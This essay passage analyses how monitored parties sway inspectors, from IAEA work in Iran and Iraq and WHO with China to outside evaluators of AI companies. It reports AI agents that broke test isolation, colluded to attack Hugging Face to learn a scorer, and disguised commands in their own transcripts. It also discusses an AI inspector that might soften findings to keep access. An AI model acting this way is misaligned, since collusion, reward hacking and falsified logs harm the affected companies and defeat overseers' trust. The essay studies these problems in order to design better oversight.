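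A state that can withdraw access can influence even an inspectorate that cares only about catching violations. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors have found a minor breach and think there is a 10% chance that the state will start a secret weapons programme next year. They would detect the programme 70% of the time with their present access, but only 20% of the time from outside the country. If publishing the breach has a 60% chance of getting them expelled, then publishing carries a 3% chance of making them miss a weapons programme they would otherwise have caught. An honest inspector might therefore describe the breach more gently, and an AI would face the same calculation.

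A state has the most leverage over inspectors while it still gives them broad access, and it loses leverage when it carries out its threats to restrict that access. If it has already restricted inspectors so much that they would detect the programme only 30% of the time, the risk from publishing falls to 0.6%.

### Checking what a state declares

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, each of these countries declares its material and the design of its nuclear facilities. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample, and they leave seals and cameras in place between visits. The basic calculation is a balance:

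*unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

A plant that starts a period with 500 kg of uranium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg should hold 520 kg. If inspectors find 512 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error explains the missing 8 kg. But this calculation leaves out uranium that the state never declared, so the plant's accounts can balance while a secret plant operates elsewhere.

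Iraq took advantage of the International Atomic Energy Agency's reliance on what states declared. Through the 1980s, its declared material at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, passed regular inspections while thousands of people worked on a weapons programme in other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere. The agency had a legal power to request special inspections of undeclared places, but had never used it to look for hidden work. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors anywhere. Iraq at first still denied having an enrichment programme. Inspectors tracked down the equipment with help from a defector and American satellite images. When they photographed it leaving on lorries, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

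The agency failed mainly because it lacked information. It had checked what Iraq declared, and there is little sign that it concealed suspicions of a weapons programme to protect its access.

The agency and its member states responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which applies only to states that agree to it. Those states must also declare things like uranium mines, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared work.

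### Iran's reductions in access

Iran accepted the protocol's measures, along with closer monitoring and limits on enrichment, in a 2015 agreement that lifted sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran began dropping its commitments in May 2019 and stopped implementing them altogether, including the protocol, on 23 February 2021.

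For a while the agency's cameras kept recording in Iran's centrifuge workshops, but Iran held on to the recordings. In remarks reproduced by the International Crisis Group, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned its Board of Governors in September 2021 that he had become significantly less confident of being able to piece the record together. Iran removed the monitoring equipment in June 2022.

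Ordinary inspections of declared nuclear material continued until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear sites. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025), inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones, and Iran wrote that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council.

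On 20 November 2025 the Board urged Iran to comply fully and to account for its enriched uranium. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day, and *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) attributes the cancellation to the Board's action. The United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026. In November, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear power plant.

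Iran's planned enrichment plant at Isfahan shows how a seemingly minor reporting rule can matter. Until February 2021, Iran had to send the agency design information as soon as it decided to build a nuclear facility. It then went back to an older rule that normally lets a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The agency says Iran had no right to make this change. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency that it intended to establish the plant. The agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. More than a year later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*.

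### What a gap leaves behind

Inspectors rely on seals, cameras and frequent checks to show that material they measured earlier is still where they left it, so they do not remeasure everything at each visit. The agency calls an unbroken record of this kind "continuity of knowledge". When the record breaks, inspectors have to measure again, and some things can no longer be measured.

Inspectors can measure uranium again if the state presents it. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the total, so the estimate rested partly on Iran's information and the plants' past output. If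 Iran now presented 400 kg and said the bombing had buried the rest, the balance equation would show a gap of 40.9 kg but not its cause.

The IAEA says it will never be able to restore its continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and their main parts, or about heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Suppose a workshop was making 100 rotors a month when the cameras went off. Inspectors return a year later and find 900 new rotors and a ledger that lists 900. The workshop may have slowed down, or it may have made 1,200 and hidden 300. The best evidence about the missing year is the operator's ledger, so a gap in access makes an inspectorate more dependent on supplied information even after access resumes.

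The two gaps also make each other worse, because a small secret enrichment plant would need both centrifuges and uranium, and the agency can no longer account for either.

Satellite images supply only some of the missing information. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial images showed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked to go in and check, and Iran refused.

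### Whether the agency softened its conclusions

The agency's published findings about Iran have mostly become harsher as its access has shrunk. In June 2025 the Board found that Iran was violating its obligations. In September 2026 it referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. By November Grossi was reporting that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, though he did not claim that Iran had diverted any, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

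The agency was also blunt with North Korea, where it had far more to lose. In 1992 its laboratory results contradicted North Korea's account of how it had produced plutonium. The agency demanded a special inspection of two undeclared sites in early 1993. North Korea then announced that it would leave the treaty, but the agency's Board still reported the country to the Security Council.

There is better evidence that the threat of losing access has influenced the governments on the Board. In early 2021 Britain, France and Germany planned a resolution criticising Iran. Iran threatened to end the interim arrangement that kept the cameras running, and the three governments dropped the resolution after Iran agreed to talks. When the Board passed a critical resolution in June 2022, Iran removed the cameras. The Board took until June 2025 to declare Iran non-compliant over failures going back to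 2019. Much of that delay may instead have come from the same governments' efforts to revive the 2015 agreement.

Leverage also affects what the agency asks for. Grossi insists that Iran cannot suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances, yet he has urged it to take "gradual measures" toward allowing inspections again. That may be the only practical approach, but it means bargaining for access that the agency is already owed. Iran kept the Bushehr plant open to inspectors, though the fuel there matters much less to the agency than the missing stockpile. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*, which relays Iranian media, reports that the three countries presented the Bushehr inspections as proof of Iran's good faith.

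The agency's dependence on Iran for information has most visibly reduced what the agency knows and, to a lesser extent, slowed governments in acting on that knowledge. If dependence also led an inspector to soften the wording of a draft, that would be much harder to detect, because outsiders don't know what the inspector wanted to write.

### Intelligence as a second dependence

An inspectorate can partly make up for lost access with intelligence from other governments. American satellite images helped the agency choose the two sites in North Korea. Documents that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 added to the agency's questions about undeclared sites in Iran. Samples the agency took at several of those sites contained uranium particles.

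Governments that give an inspectorate intelligence choose what to hand over, and they have their own aims. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. The agency checked the names and dates and told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. Under heavy American pressure, it also reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and it was right. This is good evidence that an inspectorate can resist a powerful government that supplies it with information. But the agency's inspectors were working inside Iraq at the time, and a false claim about a site they could not enter would have been harder to disprove.

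An inspectorate that relies on intelligence can also lose its access. In November 2026 the United States was offering a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran objected that this could turn inspectors into spies, and The Business Times notes that military strikes had twice followed agency findings in the previous 18 months. The fear of spying has some basis, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that they had placed spies among the UN inspectors in Iraq.

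Presuming the worst about anyone who refuses inspection is harder to justify when innocent states also have reasons to refuse. Suppose that 30% of states in a given position have something to hide, and that 90% of those would refuse to admit inspectors. If only 20% of innocent states would refuse, a refusal raises the chance that a state is hiding something from 30% to 66%. But if innocent states fear that an inspection will give an enemy a list of targets, perhaps 80% of them would refuse too. A refusal would then be almost no evidence, because it would raise the chance only to about 33%.

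### Public praise and private frustration

The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot force its way into a country and relies on governments to report what they know about an outbreak. It is also one of the few bodies whose private and public views outsiders can compare. In June 2020 the Associated Press published a report on the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, drawing on internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings.

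In January 2020, WHO publicly praised China's response and thanked it for sharing the virus's genome immediately. According to the Associated Press, however, the genome became public more than a week after three Chinese government laboratories decoded it, and China then took at least two more weeks to give WHO detailed patient data. In recordings cited by the AP, WHO officials complained about having too little information to plan properly. One said that China was giving them news 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. They discussed how to press for more information without angering the authorities, because they worried about losing access and getting Chinese scientists into trouble.

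WHO declined to answer detailed questions unless it received the recordings or transcripts, which the Associated Press withheld to protect its sources. WHO said its staff had followed its rules, shared information equally with all member states and spoken frankly with governments.

The recordings are strong evidence that concern about access affected what WHO said in public. It is less clear that this concern affected WHO's most important decision, which was when to declare an international emergency. WHO did so on 30 January, a week after its expert committee met and failed to agree. An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO's member states concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The panel put much of the blame on cautious international rules, and on governments that waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. It did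 not conclude that WHO had delayed the declaration to please China.

It is also unclear whether praising China helped WHO gain access. WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, met China's president in late January, and an international team visited in February, but a blunter organisation might have got in sooner or not at all.

Tedros was more critical the following year, when WHO was studying where the virus came from. In March 2021 he said that a team sent to China had had difficulty getting raw data. In July he proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected the plan within days. In 2025 WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that China had still not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, or details of safety conditions at the laboratories. China might have withheld this information even if WHO had been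 less critical.

The WHO case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. WHO's public tone shifted in China's favour, but this seems to have been a deliberate tactic, and the evidence does not show a lasting change in WHO's decisions.

The panel recommended letting WHO publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and giving it access to outbreak sites at short notice. Governments revised the international health rules in 2024 but did not give WHO a right of entry.

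### An AI inspectorate, with and without the power to enter

An AI that monitored data centres in several countries would need the governments' permission to keep its sensors running and to send people in. If its designers told it to catch as many violations as possible over the long run, it might tone down a finding to keep that access, as the inspectors in the first example did. Making it more capable would not prevent this, because toning down the finding would be a way of pursuing the goal it was given.

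An AI enforcer could lose even more information from a gap in access than the nuclear agency did. After a year without inspections, it could count a data centre's chips again but would have no reliable way to find out what they had computed. A state could also copy a model trained during that year and store it anywhere, whereas 440.9 kg of uranium has to be in some physical place.

Designers could remove one of these weaknesses by making the AI publish every finding in a standard form, whatever the consequences for its access. Software could follow such a rule more reliably than officials under threat. A government could then no longer get a softer report by threatening to expel the AI, though it could still expel the AI to prevent the next report. Governments that received the findings could also still delay acting on them, as three did in 2021.

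A power to compel access would also weaken the threat of expulsion. UN inspectors in Iraq nearly had this power after 1991, when sanctions and the threat of force backed their right to go anywhere. They found and destroyed a great deal, but they still needed to learn where to look, and Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from them until 1995. It admitted making biological agents only after the inspectors had traced suspicious imports, and it revealed much more after a senior official defected.

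The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq also depended on the countries that supplied the military force behind inspections. In late 1998 the inspectors left just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and Iraq kept them out for four years. Foreign intelligence agencies guessed at what the inspectors could no longer check, and concluded that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles. Missing information can therefore lead to decisions against a monitored party as well as in its favour.

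An AI inspectorate without forces of its own would have the same problem, and nobody could realistically compel the United States or China to open a data centre. The night-watchman proposal avoids this by giving the AI enough power to act alone. A state could no longer bargain with such an AI over entry, though it could still hide a site or falsify a log. The AI would also have to use force carefully, because an attack can destroy evidence. Inspectors were visiting Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day before the bombing of June 2025 and have not been inside the bombed ones since.

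## Evaluators who depend on AI companies for access

A treaty obliges Iran to give the nuclear agency access, even when Iran refuses. Most outside evaluators of AI companies have no such right to access. The European Commission can demand documents and sometimes access to a model, but the nonprofits and firms that do much of the detailed testing get access because a company invites them. The company can also decide what they examine, how long they have access and how much they publish.

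These evaluators cannot punish anyone, but an enforcer might rely on their reports, much as China's central government relied on the firms that ran its air monitors.

### Access by invitation

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way that industry influences American AI policy, and nine named information management. The interviews are evidence of what experts believed at the time, and they were mostly about lobbying and lawmaking. Disputes over evaluators became prominent later, as companies began to let outsiders see more of their internal work.

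OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. They add that the European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments lacked features that are standard in older industries, where auditors draw extensively on non-public information.

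Some evaluators have since been given more access. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, published a report in May 2026 on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

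METR takes no money from the leading AI companies, and donors had recently promised it about $71 million, according to CNBC (2026). Anthropic pays directly for evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding such work yet, and that the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. Either would make evaluators less dependent on company fees, but METR, which already does without them, still needs a company's permission to study an unreleased model.

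### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on software-attack exercises and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. These findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, work in its offices for six days in July and August.

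OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in at OpenAI itself, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Almost all the records METR read came from the final week. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, says the inquiry covered "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the break-in at OpenAI probably matters more for judging how severe the incident was.

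OpenAI's choice of dates influenced what the report could contain. That does not prove OpenAI wanted to hide the rest, and the company published its own, less detailed account of the whole two-month incident at the same time. METR did not see that account beforehand and had no mandate to check it.

OpenAI also chose which records to supply. It first gave METR about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in, so they would have been a poor guide to how many agents had stayed out of it. After METR pointed out that the data it had were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. It had found these by searching for the name of the agents' message board.

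METR checked the larger set of transcripts against a copy of the message board by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This was a good test for accidental gaps, but OpenAI had supplied both records, so the test could have missed anything absent from both.

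METR had only OpenAI's word for other facts. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that METR was not missing any critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. It also attested that it had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, when it replaced the software the agents had been misusing.

The limit on dates also weakened METR's checks on the period it was allowed to study. OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained enough control over the system that they could have edited old messages. METR thinks they probably did not, but it could not check because it had no transcripts from those last days.

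### An AI analyst that believed what it read

Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the computing credits, worth about $400,000. METR therefore depended on OpenAI for both its evidence and the model used to analyze it. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running on that same model.

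METR found that the analyst often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made the agent's behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved the change. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the analysis was above all "very credulous".

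The agents had also studied how to falsify their own transcripts. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained a command that an agent had successfully disguised as a different one. All the examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better forgeries. METR noticed no deliberate lies from its AI analyst, but was not confident that it would have caught them.

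This is unusually direct evidence about how an AI might judge a monitored party's records, but it comes from one model working under severe time pressure. METR got somewhat better results by changing the model's instructions. It also says that people alone could not have analysed so much material in the time available.

### What METR could publish

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR was able to tell readers that, apart from the redactions it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

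OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR explains in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

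This is much better evidence of influence than an outsider's suspicion, because METR had no obvious reason to invent it. It doesn't show how much the wording changed, and OpenAI may not have asked for any softening. METR would have had the same reason for caution even if OpenAI had made no comments. The published report still contained much that was embarrassing to OpenAI, so any influence fell well short of suppressing the main findings.

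### When the company finds out late

An evaluator or a government may also have to wait for a company to notice its own incidents. More cases came to light after the Hugging Face attack, including the hacking of an Australian government website, mentioned in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That breach involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took place in June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August and notified the government in September.

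During the first delay, which lasted until August, OpenAI's staff could not have told an evaluator about the breach because they did not know about it, but an evaluator with access to the agents' logs might have found it. During the second, OpenAI knew about the breach and the Australian government did not. The dates alone do not show whether the company was protecting itself or still working out what had happened.

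### Staff who talk to evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access". The following month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CNBC reported that Balesni and Korbak believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

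OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. It did not identify the information in its public statement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were a reasonable response to a breach or a punishment for helping evaluators.

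Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account. In a letter to the company, the three asked it to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

Evaluators would lose a useful source if staff stopped talking to them. During the Hugging Face inquiry, METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. One said the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents followed one another's instructions. METR might not have learned this from the transcripts. Pursuing it further was outside the inquiry's scope.

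### The November agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR and Redwood had tried a similar arrangement between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two evaluators found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

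The table summarises the terms of that pilot and of the new agreements, based on reports by CNA, Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) and thezvi (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

| Assessor | Subject | What the public may learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood (pilot) | OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents | A broad summary of a 61-page report, with no disclosure of redactions |
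| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, with an explanation of how any redactions affect the conclusions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model through rewards | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Findings, except results about models used only inside OpenAI |
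| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms are better for readers than the pilot's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain what difference the removal makes. Readers who know that the company withheld something can be suspicious, like the buyers in Grossman's model who assume the worst about a silent seller. The pilot's evaluators could not disclose the redactions, so their readers had no such warning.

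Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are subject to tighter rules. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint therefore cannot count on raising it privately. Apollo may publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but gives the company some control over whether evidence from its critics is published. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

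Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their "blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

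The assignments are also narrow. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. thezvi points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The terms let assessors see far less than an employee could. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to retreat from it quietly.

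### The wish to be invited back

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations, has tried to define independence in its AEF-1 standard. Under the standard, the company being evaluated should not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator should clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

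Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He contrasts it with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. One of his examples is an assessment of Anthropic that recorded no simultaneous employment, although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. He cites METR's own published disclosures, so METR had told readers more than the checklist question required.

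His objection about future access is harder to answer with disclosure. In his invented example, an evaluator fears that the company will never hire him or invite him back unless he writes a glowing report. A rule could require an evaluator with a job offer to disclose it or step aside. But almost every evaluator hopes to be invited back, so disclosing that hope would not help readers tell which evaluators are compromised.

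Some evidence suggests that evaluators feel this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her without naming the evaluators or saying what they left out. Her account fits METR's footnote, but it is second-hand.

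A company could also get friendlier reports by renewing its agreements with lenient evaluators more often than with strict ones, without changing any evaluator's behaviour. Suppose it starts with ten of each, and each year renews its agreements with 90% of the lenient evaluators and 60% of the strict ones. After three years, about seven lenient evaluators and two strict ones would remain. Every report could be sincere, and a study of individual reports might find no sign of pressure.

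METR described the Hugging Face attack in damaging detail in August, and OpenAI gave it another assignment in November. This is evidence that evaluators don't always lose access when they criticise a company. But OpenAI was under intense public pressure at the time and agreed to less than METR had asked for, so this one renewal is weak evidence of how a critical evaluator would be treated when public pressure is lower.

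Other critics point to money and personal ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and how staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well qualified to evaluate models.

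These ties give companies an opportunity to influence evaluators and may reduce public trust in those evaluators. Bak-Coleman says his argument is about the structure, not individuals' actions or intentions. Neither he nor Curi identifies a case in which an evaluator changed a finding because of such a tie.

### What cooperation can obtain

In *The Benefits of Capture* (2012), the legal scholar Dorit Rubinstein Reiss defends close relations between regulators and industry, arguing that cooperation can yield information that a hostile regulator would not get. The Hugging Face inquiry offers some support. OpenAI invited the researchers for two days, then asked them back twice. It switched off filters that had blocked their analysis and, by the end, let them process data ten times as fast as at the start. METR's Ajeya Cotra told The Indian Express that the team learned important things about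 how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. A company merely complying with a legal demand might have handed over only the first 285 transcripts.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only to meet a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks AI companies could give much more access. She points out that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

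METR was cautious in drafting partly because it worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators. That worry makes sense only while companies are free to refuse. A right of entry would largely remove it, though evaluators would still want staff to answer questions willingly.

California may move towards requiring AI companies to admit evaluators. In September 2026 it adopted standards for organisations that verify AI systems and created a registry of evaluators. The governor also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced AI companies and set standards for an adequate audit. If the state required companies to admit an evaluator but let them choose which one, they could still favour lenient evaluators.

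## Which parts of the channel an AI enforcer would inherit

A legal right of entry would remove one of an evaluator's reasons for caution. Replacing the evaluator with an AI would remove others, such as the hope of a job at the company. But information passes through many steps between a monitored party and an enforcer's decision. Using an AI would reduce some weaknesses in those steps and leave others in place, and it could make a few worse than they are for human officials.

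The closest evidence on these changes comes from language models doing other work, such as screening job applicants or answering questions about disputed territory, so any conclusions about enforcement are extrapolations.

### What would probably shrink

An AI enforcer should ease the shortage of reading time more than any other part of the channel. METR's investigators said people alone could not have analysed OpenAI's transcripts in the time available, but a model was able to read them. The benefit depends on the model reading critically, which the one METR used often failed to do.

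An AI enforcer would probably also rely less on industry for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) observes that regulators of fast-moving technology need technical fluency even to ask meaningful questions. A model trained on the published literature on chip design, chemistry and accounting would bring much of that fluency to every case. It would know less about a company's unpublished methods, which are the ones the company would be most likely to use to evade a rule.

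The model itself could create a new dependence. Few companies can build the most capable models, and an enforcer of AI rules would monitor those same companies. An agency could use a weaker model from a company it does not monitor, but it would give up some expertise.

Career and social ties would have little direct effect on an AI, but they could still affect the people who maintain it, write its rules and hear appeals against its decisions. An AI may also come to share the outlook of those it monitors without such ties. METR's AI analyst had no social ties to OpenAI, yet it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This took a single document, whereas human officials usually take years to absorb an industry's outlook. The analyst's operators could at least start the next case with a fresh copy, so that the outlook doesn't carry over.

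### What would probably persist

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) lists tasks for which he thinks only a developer could take primary responsibility, including giving the government models to test before release, watching for illicit requests from users, and reporting how people use the models. Even if the agency were more capable, the developer would still have the models and the logs. Ball also notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly, so an enforcer would keep needing new information.

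Dickinson goes further, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge exists only in scattered pieces, held by people who may be unable to put it into words. Dickinson writes that no central decision maker could gather it all, "however advanced its AI". One of his examples is deciding how much fire insurance to buy for his new house. He says neither he nor anyone else could have known the answer until he decided.

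His subject is lawmaking, where a good decision depends on what people want and what risks they will accept. An enforcer with a few narrow rules mostly needs to know about past events, such as how many chips an operator ran last month. Somebody usually has a record of these events but may have good reason not to share it. Hayek's argument therefore applies more strongly to the people who set the limit than to the AI that enforces it.

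An AI enforcer would also still need access, though AI might change how much leverage that need gives a state. In the earlier example of the honest inspector, publishing a minor breach added a 3% chance of missing a secret weapons programme, because expulsion would cut the chance of detecting one from 70% to 20%. If AI analysis of satellite images and trade records raised detection without access to 40%, the added risk would fall to 1.8%. But the same AI would probably also make inspections more effective, and if detection with access rose to 90%, the added risk would return to 3%. AI would weaken the threat of expulsion only if it improved detection without access by more than it improved detection with access.

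### Shared errors

Suppose a trick for hiding a violation fools any given inspector with probability 0.3, and 20 inspectors examine the same site. If they make mistakes independently, all 20 fail with probability 0.3²⁰, or about 3 times in 100 billion. If the inspectors are 20 copies of one model reading the same evidence, they may all fail 3 times in 10.

Researchers call the widespread use of one model algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the concern that institutions using the same model will make perfectly correlated errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises another of their results, that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each institution yet leave society worse off than noisier evaluators that err independently.

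Using 20 different models might help an agency less than it expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong.

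Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers filling the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If they all used one model, 75% would get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and some employers would have drawn the same model, so not all of that 20% is error. But it is still far above what independent mistakes would produce.

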